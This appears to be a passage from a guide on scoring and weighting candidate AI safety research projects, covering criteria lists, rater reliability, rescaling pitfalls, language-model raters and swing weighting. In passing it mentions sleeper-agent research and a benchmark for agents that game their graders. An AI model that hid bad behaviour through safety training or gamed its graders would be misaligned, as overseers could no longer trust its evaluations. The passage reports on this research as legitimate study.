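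Scorers also have to rate the project itself, not how well it is explained. The rubric for the MATS plans gave up to 20 points for whether a plan *explained* the importance, tractability and neglectedness of the work. A fellow could presumably get full marks by explaining clearly that hundreds of people were already working on the problem. That makes sense for a program teaching people to write grant applications, but a group that used the rubric to choose projects would reward good writing. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) found only weak correlations between plan scores and mentors' evaluations, from 0.23 in one cohort to 0.06 two cohorts later, though the rubric had changed in between.

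### What the published lists leave out

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published several sets of criteria for safety projects, written for different purposes. None of these sets would provide all the columns for a decision matrix.

The longest list is the "x-risk sheet" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Eight of the sheet's 15 questions concern long-term impact, such as which hazards the work would reduce directly and whether it depends on human reliability. Six concern the balance between safety and general capabilities, and the last invites clarifications. Eight of the 15 are checkboxes, but a group shouldn't count the ticks, because according to the instructions no single answer settles whether the work is relevant. The sheet is for analyzing a paper's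 contribution, so it doesn't cover cost, deadlines or who would do the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss importance, neglectedness and tractability separately from the sheet.

Sherburn's list is much more practical. His 11 headings are impact, clarity of the question, relevance of the approach, mentorship, feedback loops, efficiency, resources, excitement, timespan, downsides and leaveability, meaning how easily he could quit if the project went badly or something better came along. The list works well as a checklist, but if the headings became 11 equally weighted columns, impact and downsides would get about 9% each and the other 82% would go to how clear, convenient and pleasant the project is. The list also has no heading for whether someone else is already doing the work.

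| Source | Path to lower risk | Neglectedness | Speed of feedback | Fit with the team | Harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interest only | No |
| Hendrycks and Woodside | Yes | Yes | No | No | Discussed, not scored |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika (the sheet) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sherburn's heuristics | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perez | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
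| MATS research plan | Yes | Yes | No | In part | Yes |

Perez gets "in part" for neglectedness because he checks whether another team is solving exactly the same problem. If one is, he would join them or do something else. One commenter on the interview thought this left a large gap. The commenter described Perez's method as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. They wrote that this would reliably produce publications, but that somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway.

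Perez replied that some existing research agendas are promising but have too few people working on them, so a fast team might double the amount of good work on one. He added that people who don't find those agendas promising shouldn't follow his approach, and that he sometimes works the other way, starting from a problem and reasoning back to a project. The disagreement is partly about whether the field lacks ideas or people to execute them. A group has to take a view on that before it can score neglectedness, because a popular topic can still be neglected if most of the activity is talk.

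Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that researchers give neglectedness too much weight because it is often the easiest of the three factors to estimate. As a result, researchers dismiss a problem just because other people are interested in it.

More recent guidance relies less on lists and more on practice. LASR Labs, a 13-week research program in London, says that choosing the question is often the highest-leverage decision in a project. In the first week of its January 2027 program, participants evaluate a handful of candidate projects before saying which they prefer. Every project has to address a concrete threat model. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests relying on a mentor to help choose the first project or two. Someone without a mentor can start by replicating and extending an existing paper, which counts in favor of D if the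 group is new to research.

### Criteria that matter most in safety work

The first criterion is a believable path from the project to lower risk. Garrett and colleagues dropped their second idea, a better version of information theory, after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment and they couldn't give a good one. This test is useful, but a group can apply it too strictly. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, so work can reduce risk by making safety features cheaper, improving monitoring tools or changing attitudes among developers. For project B, a believable path might be that developers run the benchmark before release and delay agents that do badly. This path is indirect, but it is specific enough for a skeptic to question whether any developer would follow it.

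Sherburn goes further and suggests estimating the "microdooms" a project averts, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. A commenter doubted that a one-person project would ever avert one microdoom and proposed the nanodoom, a thousandth of that. Averting one nanodoom would still amount to saving about eight people alive today. Estimates this small are very hard to check. Each is also a total rather than a single criterion, because it already accounts for the project's chance of success and what others would have done.

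Speed of feedback appears in half of the lists in the table. Perez treats an experiment that takes more than a day to run as a warning sign, because nobody can run it overnight and read the results the next morning. He is also wary of projects that need a month of preparation before the first experiment. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. RLHF probably took a skilled team many months to set up.

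Fast feedback can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* (2026) describes how interpretability researchers could quickly explain 40% to 60% of what a model was doing in some task and get interesting-looking results, even though the behavior that mattered for safety may have been in the last 1%. Some work can't get quick experimental feedback. Perez's team built "sleeper agents", models whose hidden bad behavior survived safety training, partly because a colleague had spent a week thinking about what kind of misbehaving model would be worth building. Project C is theoretical, so its feedback will be slow, and its tractability score of 2 should already reflect that.

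Groups now also have to consider how much of a project AI agents can do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents try to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days and nine agents reached 0.97 in five more days, but that the gains vanished in production. Later in the year, Anthropic (2026) had agents develop training methods for ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

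These were well-specified problems with a score to improve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* similarly reports that OpenAI's research agents carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. In the group's table, B and D look much more like these tasks than C does.

It's unclear whether that helps B and D. Agents make a project more tractable for every group, which also makes it less neglected. If the group expected someone else to run the replication soon and lowered D's neglectedness from 6 to 4, D would fall from second place to last, with a total of 6.2. A separate column for "agents can do this" would hide these opposing effects, because the group would have to decide whether a high score was good or bad. It seems better to include the agents' help in the tractability score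 and to score neglectedness as the chance that nobody else will do the work in time.

Agents can also change the rows. If they cut D from six months to three weeks, the group could do both C and D instead of choosing between them. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests postponing projects that are mostly engineering until agents can carry out a detailed plan. The case for waiting is weaker when people need the result soon, or when doing the work by hand teaches the group what to ask the agents for.

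Predictions about which fields agents will automate are still rough. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026), a forum post by someone new to the field, scores ten areas from 1 to 5 on how easily people can check results and how much AI companies stand to gain from automating the work. Interpretability gets 5 and 4. Agent foundations, the theory closest to project C, gets 1 on both. One commenter expected all the fields to be automated at about the same time, once models become good at open-ended exploration. Another thought the parts hardest to automate were also the most important.

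### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose someone in the group points out that tractability covers two things: whether the team can finish in six months and whether the project gives fast feedback. The group splits the column in two, gives each new column the old weight of 0.3, and sees no reason to change any scores. The weights now sum to 1.3, so the group divides each weight by 1.3.

| Project | Original total | Total with tractability split |
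|---|---|---|
| D: interpretability replication | 6.6 (2nd) | 7.15 (1st) |
| B: grader-gaming benchmark | 6.3 (4th) | 6.69 (2nd) |
| A: written reasoning | 6.5 (3rd) | 6.62 (3rd) |
| C: theory of correction | 6.9 (1st) | 5.77 (4th) |

C drops from first to last, although nobody has learned anything new about it. The two columns together now have 46% of the weight, up from 30%, while importance has fallen from 40% to 31%. A much smaller weight on the second column would also have changed the winner, since any weight above about 0.043 before rescaling puts D ahead of C.

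The group can fix the arithmetic by dividing the original weight of 0.3 equally between the two columns, at 0.15 each. Every total then stays the same if the scores do. Splitting a criterion this way can be worthwhile, because the group can score the parts separately and may find that they differ.

People don't always adjust the weights correctly, though. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988), Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt asked people to weight the same three objectives, which different versions split into three, four, five or six criteria. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's overall judgements of the options. The researchers thought the extra detail made those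 objectives more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

Later work complicates this finding. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998), reanalyzed data from earlier experiments and argued that averages over a large group don't show what any individual did. Average weights also tend toward equality, which can look like a splitting effect. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reported an experiment in which dividing a criterion could raise or lower its weight. One proposed cause is that the numbers people give mostly reflect their ranking of the criteria and don't fully reflect how strongly they feel about them. So a group can't assume that splitting a criterion will always inflate its weight, or correct for splitting with a fixed discount.

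*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models the effect as people starting from equal weights and adjusting them too little. Suppose the members of the group believe the weights in their table should be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but move only halfway there from an equal split. With four criteria, they would write down 0.325, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.175, and C would still narrowly beat D, by 6.70 to 6.68. If they listed tractability as two criteria, each half would start at 0.2 and move halfway towards 0.15, ending at 0.175, for a combined weight of 0.35. D would then win by 6.90 to 6.25, although nobody had meant to give tractability extra weight.

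Other overlaps are harder to see because the columns have different names. A "believable path to lower risk" column partly repeats importance. If the group scores importance as the expected effect of its own six months of work, rather than as the value of solving the problem, the importance score already includes tractability.

Two criteria can have similar scores across projects without being duplicates. Project C scores highest on both importance and neglectedness, but those are separate facts about it. To check whether two criteria are duplicates, the group can imagine a project that scores high on one and low on the other, and ask whether the difference would matter if all the other scores stayed the same. For example, a study might be certain to finish in six months but give no results until the fifth month. If the group wouldn't mind the wait, knowing that the study will finish, it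 doesn't need a separate column for feedback.

### When a project could do harm

A safety project can make things worse, most obviously by helping developers build more capable AI sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a capabilities externality. Training a model on people's preferences can have this effect, since users tend to prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on both general abilities and safety, and favoring work that improves safety by more than it would have improved anyway.

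Safety work might also backfire in other ways. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* argued that progress on the problems people can easily see often makes the ones they can't see worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. This commenter was much less worried that such progress would give people false confidence, but another thought both worries were reasonable.

Adding a column for low risk of harm can still leave a dangerous project in first place. Imagine a fifth project, E, a training method that makes agents slightly easier to monitor and much more capable. It scores 9 for importance, 8 for tractability, 7 for neglectedness and 8 for team fit, for a total of 8.2. The group adds the new column with a weight of 0.1, reduces the other weights to make room, and gives E a 0 and every other project a 10. E still wins, with 7.38 against 7.21 for C, because a project can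 lose at most one point in this column, however dangerous it is. The column also rewards projects for being harmless, and projects that achieve nothing can most easily earn those points.

For serious harm, a floor is safer. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, describes roughly this approach in *Our grantmaking process*. It tries to screen out any proposal with a high enough probability of a large downside. It is most concerned about work that could significantly speed up AI progress, but also about "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safer than it is. Hendrycks and Woodside applied a similar filter before rating anything, covering only areas where researchers could avoid capabilities externalities.

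A floor is useful for harm that is large or irreversible, especially when it would fall on people who had no say in the project. It is also useful for harm that the group can recognize but can't put a number on, such as the harm from publishing instructions for an attack that nobody can yet defend against. In that case the group might change the project instead of dropping it, for example by sharing the details only with the affected developers.

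Smaller harms should lower a project's score rather than exclude it. Almost any safety result is some use to people building more capable systems, so a floor that excluded every such result would leave very little to work on. In a sample x-risk sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a method for detecting hidden malicious behavior in neural networks. They noted that it could make militaries trust AI more and so hasten its use in weapons, but concluded that the work would still lower risk overall.

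When a project's harm and benefit are both changes in the same risk, the simplest approach is to score importance on the net effect. If project B would help developers catch cheating agents but also give them a target for training stronger ones, its 6 for importance should reflect both effects. A scale from 0 to 10 can't represent a negative net effect, so a group using one has to take any project that would do more harm than good off the list. The ARM Fund's reviewers score applications from −5 to +5, so they can mark a harmful project as worse than doing nothing.

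## Scoring the projects on a common scale

The group gave project C a 2 for tractability and project D a 9. One member may have meant that C has a one-in-five chance of working, while another may have meant only that C is the hardest project on the list. If members use the numbers differently, averaging their scores combines answers to different questions.

Grant reviewers also struggle to score on a common scale. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, reviewers score applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and each number is labelled with a single adjective. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) explains that NIH leaves the difference between "exceptional" and "outstanding" open so that reviewers can use their own judgement. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*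 (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found no agreement in how reviewers turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), each reviewer was consistent, but they didn't share a rule for converting weaknesses into numbers.

### An anchored scale for tractability

An anchored scale supplies that rule by describing each level before anyone scores. The scale below is for the group's six-month projects. The "planned result" is what will exist after six months, according to the project's three-line description.

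| Score | Chance of the planned result | What this usually looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The project needs something the group can't get, such as the parameters of a private model. |
| 2 | About 20% | Nobody has solved even a simplified version, and the group has no method it expects to work. The first sign of progress could take months. If the main idea fails, there will be little that anyone else can use. |
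| 5 | About 50% | A method exists, but nobody has tried at least one essential step on this kind of problem. The group can test that step within six weeks. If it fails, a smaller result is still likely. |
| 8 | About 80% | Someone has done something very similar, and the group already has the code, data, model access and budget. First results should arrive within two weeks. The main risk is ordinary delay. |
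| 10 | Nearly certain | The group has done the same kind of work before, and only routine steps remain. |

Members can use the numbers in between. If the description and the percentage point to different scores, they should go by the percentage, since the descriptions are there to help them estimate it. The percentages also give the scale a true zero and make a 4 worth twice a 2, so the group could multiply these scores as well as add them.

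A project can score high on this scale by aiming for very little, such as only a literature review, so its importance score has to be based on that same planned result.

A good anchor describes something scorers can check. The Unjournal (2026), an organization that commissions public evaluations of research, scores papers on their relevance to global decisions. A 9 or 10 means the paper directly informs a decision that a major funder or policymaker is making now, and the scorer can name the organization. A 5 or 6 means the paper is only generally relevant to global welfare. A group scoring safety projects could write a similar rule for importance, for example by allowing an 8 only if someone can name a developer who would act on the result.

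### Filling in the table

It helps to score one criterion at a time, giving all four projects a tractability score before moving on to importance. The scorer then only has to keep one set of anchors in mind. This order also makes a general impression of a project less likely to influence all its scores.

A weakness on one criterion can also worsen a proposal's scores on others. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) had 605 experienced reviewers score short summaries of proposals on several criteria. Some reviewers read a version in which only the investigator looked risky, and others read one in which the scientific approach looked risky too. The added weakness concerned only the approach, but the average score for the research environment worsened from 2.49 to 3.01 on a nine-point scale where lower is better. The scores for significance and innovation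 worsened by nearly half a point each.

Charity Entrepreneurship suggests studying an important factor for a few hours and then rating every idea on it. For example, a researcher might spend three hours looking into who funds an area and then rate all the ideas on availability of funding. Charity Entrepreneurship makes an exception for strength of evidence, because the researcher has to look up separate studies for each idea anyway. Neglectedness suits this approach well for the group, because one afternoon spent finding out who works on what would inform all four scores.

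Members should score projects alone before discussing them. In a 2017 study, Pier and colleagues recruited 42 experienced reviewers into four mock NIH panels, which all drew on the same 25 applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels was 0.67, but the panels' final scores agreed with one another no better than chance, at −0.05.

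In the 2017 paper, the researchers traced part of this to moments when reviewers questioned whether a colleague's score matched the comments. Panels that spent more time on such talk converged more. Each panel was working out what the numbers meant as it went along, and each arrived at a different meaning. A written scale settles some of these meanings before scoring begins.

Discussion is still useful for exchanging facts. Each member could first fill in a private copy of the table. The group could then compare the copies and discuss only the entries that differ by three points or more, after which members would rescore privately. If one member knows of a proof technique that might work for C, the others should hear about it before they settle on a 2.

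Each score should also come with a range. A member might give C a 2 for tractability with a range of 1 to 4, meaning they think there is an 80% chance their score would fall in that range after a week of reading. The ranges help explain disagreements. If one member says 2 (1 to 3) and another says 6 (5 to 8), they are probably imagining different projects and should talk. If the ranges are 1 to 7 and 2 to 8, neither knows much, and they would learn more by reading than by talking.

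Even one person's scores change over time. Schmaling and Gallo asked 83 of their reviewers to score the same summaries again two weeks later. They measured consistency on a scale where 1 means all the variation in scores reflects real differences and 0 means none does. For the overall score, consistency was 0.61 for a strong proposal and 0.00 for one with a risky approach, although the second figure comes from only 26 people.

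### When a column counts for more than its weight

A criterion affects the ranking only through differences between projects' scores, so a criterion with widely spread scores has more influence than its weight suggests. In the group's table, tractability can separate two projects by up to 2.1 points and importance by up to 2.0, although importance has the larger weight.

The problem is much worse when the columns hold raw data. A post on the EA Forum compares three fictional malaria charities on cost-effectiveness (60% of the weight), potential scale (20%) and strength of evidence (20%). It measures cost-effectiveness in lives saved per $100,000 (21 for one charity and 18 for another) and scale in lives saved per year. The figures for scale are so much larger that the ranking follows that column. Counting lives in tens of thousands would have made scale matter much less, and measuring cost-effectiveness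 per $100 million would have made that column dominate instead.

Scores based on impressions can have the same problem in a milder form. Charity Entrepreneurship describes an evaluator who gives widely varying scores for scale, including many sevens and eights, but gives almost every idea a four or five for tractability. Scale ends up with more influence, even if the evaluator thinks tractability matters more.

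Charity Entrepreneurship's remedy is the z-score, which measures how far a score lies from the average of its column, in standard deviations:

z-score = (score − column average) / column standard deviation

The group's importance scores average 7 with a standard deviation of 1.87, so C's 10 becomes 1.60 and D's 5 becomes −1.07. After this step, every column has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so only the weights determine how much each column counts. Charity Entrepreneurship gives three other reasons for using z-scores. They let people combine measures in different units, such as dollars and millions of people. They also show how an idea compares with the rest of the list and make unusual values easy to spot.

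The main alternative is min-max rescaling, which sets the lowest score in each column to 0 and the highest to 1:

rescaled score = (score − column minimum) / (column maximum − column minimum)

Both methods remove differences in spread between columns, even when those differences reflect the projects themselves and not just how people scored them. Suppose three projects score 5 for tractability and the fourth scores 6, because they are about equally tractable. Min-max rescaling turns that one-point gap into the full range from 0 to 1, and z-scores turn it into a gap of 2.3 standard deviations. This minor difference in tractability then counts as much as the difference in importance between a trivial problem and a vital one.

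### How a worthless project can change the winner

Rescaling also makes each project's score depend on what else is on the list. With min-max rescaling, the group's four projects score 0.60 (C), 0.48 (A), 0.45 (D) and 0.44 (B). Suppose someone adds project E, a study of a flaw in a model that nobody uses any more. E scores 0 for importance, 5 for tractability, 5 for neglectedness and 7 for team fit. Adding E changes which project ranks first, even though nobody would choose E itself.

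| Project | Total on the fixed 0–10 scale | Min-max total without E | Min-max total with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: theory of correction | 6.9 (1st) | 0.60 (1st) | 0.600 (3rd) |
| D: interpretability replication | 6.6 (2nd) | 0.45 (3rd) | 0.650 (1st) |
| A: written reasoning | 6.5 (3rd) | 0.48 (2nd) | 0.603 (2nd) |
| B: grader-gaming benchmark | 6.3 (4th) | 0.44 (4th) | 0.597 (4th) |
| E: flaw in a disused model | 3.2 (5th) | – | 0.245 (5th) |

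This is a rank reversal. E has the lowest importance score, which widens that column's range from five points to ten and halves the value of each point. C's five-point lead over D in importance was worth 0.40 before E was added and is worth 0.20 now. The other three columns don't change, because E's scores fall within their existing ranges.

Z-scores have the same weakness. C leads D by 0.29 to −0.12 without E, but adding E puts D ahead by 0.31 to 0.22. The forum post's malaria example adds a fourth charity, which asks mosquitoes to stop spreading the disease and expects to save a life for every $10. Its numbers are so extreme that the differences between the other three charities almost vanish in two of the columns. The ranking of those three then depends mostly on strength of evidence, and the charity that had come last moves into first place.

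On a fixed anchored scale, adding or removing a project doesn't change another project's total, because people score each project against the written descriptions. For raw data such as budgets, the group can prevent such changes by fixing the end points in advance, for instance by deciding that a budget of $0 scores 10 and a budget of $200,000 scores 0.

A fixed scale has drawbacks. Writing anchors for four criteria might take an afternoon, and some will need revising when AI agents turn work that deserved a 2 into work that deserves an 8. The scores may also cover only part of the scale. If every project scores between 6 and 8 for importance, that column will hardly affect the ranking despite its weight of 0.4. That is appropriate if the projects are similarly important, but people may just be avoiding the ends of the scale. The group then has to go back to the anchors to decide which explanation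 is right, a question that z-scores would have hidden.

People can also bring the problem back by scoring projects against each other instead of against the anchors. After seeing a worthless project, a member may feel that D deserves more than a 5 for importance. Anyone who wants to change an old score because of a new project should have to point to the anchor that justifies the change.

### How far raters agree

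The three members of the group will do most of the scoring, perhaps with an outside expert for the criteria they know least about. It's worth marking which scores come from the person who proposed the project. Research on grant review gives some idea of how much the scorers will disagree.

The most discouraging result comes from the 2018 study by Pier and colleagues. They had 43 reviewers score and critique the same 25 NIH applications and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

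Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argued that others had read too much into this. All 25 applications had won funding, either at once or after revision, so they came from roughly the top 18%. When all the applications are good, they differ little in quality, so most of the variation in scores comes from disagreement between reviewers. Each application also had only a few ratings. Erosheva and colleagues analyzed two sets of applications that covered the whole range of quality, 72 to one biomedical program and 2,076 to NIH. In both sets, reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, was above 0.6.

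The group has presumably already dropped its weaker ideas, so its four projects are more like the 25 funded applications than the full range. Its members will probably agree on which of 20 rough ideas are poor, but disagree on how to rank the last four. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81% to 82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% for the top ones. Their scores for the poorer applications were further apart, though, so reviewers could agree that a proposal fell short but disagree about how far short it fell.

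*Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65, still below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good.

Choosing better reviewers may not help much. Reviewers picked for their subject expertise disagreed roughly 15% more than others, possibly because they noticed more to argue about. Those required to review in depth disagreed roughly 6% less. Hesselberg and colleagues expect more from clearer criteria, structured forms and example scores, but warn that the gains will probably be small. More than half of the variation in disagreement was specific to a particular reviewer reading a particular application.

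Scores that are close together aren't necessarily reliable. At one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores were closest together but reliability was lowest, because nearly all applications got similar scores. This may also partly explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of European Union research proposals, which generally scored well. If all three members give every project a 7 for importance, they agree perfectly, but those scores don't help them choose between projects.

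### What averaging fixes

Averaging cancels out part of the random error in individual scores. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent raters has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.25, which is typical of the Norwegian figures, three raters reach 0.50 and it takes nine to reach 0.75.

It is more useful for the group to know how often errors would reverse the order of two projects. Suppose C really is 0.3 points better than D, and each member's score for each criterion is typically off by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation) in a random direction. A single member would then rank D above C about 40% of the time. Averaging the scores of three members would reduce this to 33%, and averaging nine would reduce it to 22%. The 1.5-point error is an assumption, but not an extreme one for scores based on impressions. With only three people, a lead of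 0.3 points is weak evidence that C is better.

Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the raters share. All three members may overestimate their own coding skills, or they may all have heard about project A from the same enthusiastic colleague. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the individual errors 1.5 points, the average of three raters is typically off by about 1.3 points, and the average of 100 is still off by about 1. Adding someone from outside the group who has read different things can reduce the shared error, which adding a fourth member with the same background can't do.

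An average can also hide what people know. If two members give C a 1 for tractability and the third gives it a 4, the average is 2, the same as if all three had said 2. The member who said 4 may have a good reason or may have misread the project, and the group should find out which.

When members disagree about a criterion, averaging their scores reduces that criterion's influence. For example, if members rank the projects in opposite orders on neglectedness, the projects' average scores will all be near the middle, and neglectedness will hardly affect the totals. This is reasonable if nobody knows how neglected the projects are. But if the members disagreed only because they defined neglectedness differently, the group has in effect dropped the criterion by accident.

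A consistently harsh or lenient scorer doesn't change the ranking if everyone scores every project. For example, a member who scores everything one point lower lowers every total equally. Even in the Norwegian data, where different people reviewed different applications, Hesselberg and colleagues found that correcting for each reviewer's harshness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

### Language models as raters

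A language model can score 100 ideas in the time a person takes to score one, which makes it appealing as an extra rater. The Unjournal has built a similar prototype that finds new papers automatically and uses AI models to score them from 0 to 10 on five criteria with written anchors. The weights depend on how prominent the work already is. Relevance to decisions gets the most weight in both cases, at 40% for prominent papers and 30% for the rest. The promise of the methods gets 10% for prominent papers and 25% for the rest, because an evaluation could draw attention to rigorous work that people have overlooked.

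The total, out of 100, estimates how useful it would be to commission an independent evaluation, not how good the paper is, so a well-known paper with flaws can outscore a rigorous but obscure one. The Unjournal calibrates the AI scores against 353 past decisions by its own team. This can correct scores that are too high, but it will also carry over any mistakes the team makes consistently. People still choose the papers. A second person rates each suggested paper without seeing the first rating, and the team votes on papers that average at least 65%.

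Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models can tell which ideas will work. They collected pairs of competing AI methods from conference papers and asked models which one had done better on a set of benchmarks. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Off-the-shelf models of the time did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined with a tool for finding related papers was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

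Human experts found the task hard too. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority view of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system, a difference of only seven pairs. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, so it wasn't just recalling results. A later project, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), built a larger set of 11,488 pairs to train much smaller models for the same task.

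These systems predict which method will score better on a benchmark. They might help the group estimate whether one technique for project B will beat another, but they don't predict whether B matters more than C.

More generally, a model's score may reflect how well the proposal is written. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, had a language model write a confidently worded and a cautiously worded version of each of 504 papers submitted to a major machine learning conference, keeping the scientific content the same. Six other models then reviewed both versions, and all six gave the confident version the higher score more often, between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. The preference was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version.

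Hedging seems to lower scores more than confident wording raises them. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell with all three models they tested this way. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two of the six models. A safety researcher who qualifies every claim may therefore score lower than a colleague who writes normally.

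Agreement with human reviewers doesn't rule out this bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the reviewers slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.88 against 0.84). The models' scores also differed a lot. GPT-5.5 gave the rewritten papers about 3.6 out of 10 on average, while Qwen3 VL gave them about 8, so a group should have the same model score every project. It should also have the model score each project several times, because repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on the model.

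Models can also miss differences in substance. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, made 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas. Some changed only the style, while others removed supporting detail, introduced a logical flaw or added useful information. On average, four general-purpose models scored the better idea higher only 50% of the time, with ties counted as failures. A sound idea in plain language beat a weak one in persuasive language 55% of the time. Scores for clarity and feasibility were the most sensitive to style, and feasibility is close to what the group means by tractability.

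Three of those four models were small. Without any background literature, one model recognized the better idea 86% of the time and another 2%, so the average is a poor guide to how well the best current models judge ideas. Telling the models to allow for style hardly helped. Adding a separate module, trained to describe each idea's style to the judge, raised the two averages to 76% and 90%.

More simply, one person can rewrite all the projects in the same plain three-line form before anyone scores them, which should help human raters too. The group can also test the model on its own projects. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) took real proposals to a British funder and deliberately made them worse in six respects, including the timeline and the team's competence. The group could do the same with project A by having the model score two versions,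 one in which the project has access to the models it needs and one in which it has lost that access. If the tractability score doesn't fall, the group shouldn't use the scoring model for tractability.

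## Setting the weights

The group gave importance a weight of 0.4, tractability 0.3, neglectedness 0.2 and team fit 0.1. In an additive model, these weights only set how many points on one criterion offset a point on another, though a member asked to explain them would probably say that importance matters most.

Each point on the anchored tractability scale stands for ten percentage points in the chance of getting the planned result, so the group's weights imply that three extra points of importance would make up for a drop of 40 percentage points in that chance. A member can object to that trade without having a view on whether importance matters more than tractability in general.

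The right weight for a factor also depends on how much one point on its scale is worth. If the group stretched the importance scale so that the old 5 to 10 became 0 to 10, each new point would be worth half an old one. The weight on importance would then have to halve relative to the other weights, even though nobody's values had changed.

The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of buying a family car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety hardly helps the family choose. It should then have a small weight on a scale that runs from the worst car on the list to the best, even though most people would say safety is very important and give it a large weight. According to Parnell and Trainor (2009), many analysts who don't know the theory set weights by importance alone and ignore the range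 from worst to best.

### Dividing 100 points

The quickest way to get weights is to give each member 100 points to divide among the criteria. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) call this budget allocation in *Ratings and rankings*. Each member divides the points privately, the group discusses any large differences, and someone averages the results. With four criteria this takes perhaps ten minutes.

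The weakness is that people usually look only at the names of the criteria. The Government Analysis Function calls this "simple weighting" and says it is not a valid way to assess weights. The weights can also depend on how finely the group has divided its criteria. A group that uses this method should at least read the weights back as trades, as above, and change any that sound wrong.

### Swing weighting

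Swing weighting asks about specific improvements instead. For a table with a fixed scale, the steps are:

1. Write down the lowest and highest score in each column.
2. Imagine a project with the lowest score on every criterion.
3. Choose the criterion that would be most valuable to raise from its lowest score to its highest, and give that improvement, or swing, a rating of 100.
4. Rate the other swings against it. A swing worth half as much gets 50.
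5. Divide each rating by the number of points in the swing, to get the value of one point.
6. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

Step 5 is unnecessary in the British guides' method, which rescales every column so that the worst option scores 0 and the best 100. The Government Analysis Function suggests ranking the swings before rating them, because people judge order more consistently than size.

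Scores in the group's table run from 5 to 10 for importance, 2 to 9 for tractability, 3 to 9 for neglectedness and 5 to 9 for team fit. Under the original weights, the swing in tractability already counts for slightly more than the swing in importance (2.1 points against 2.0).

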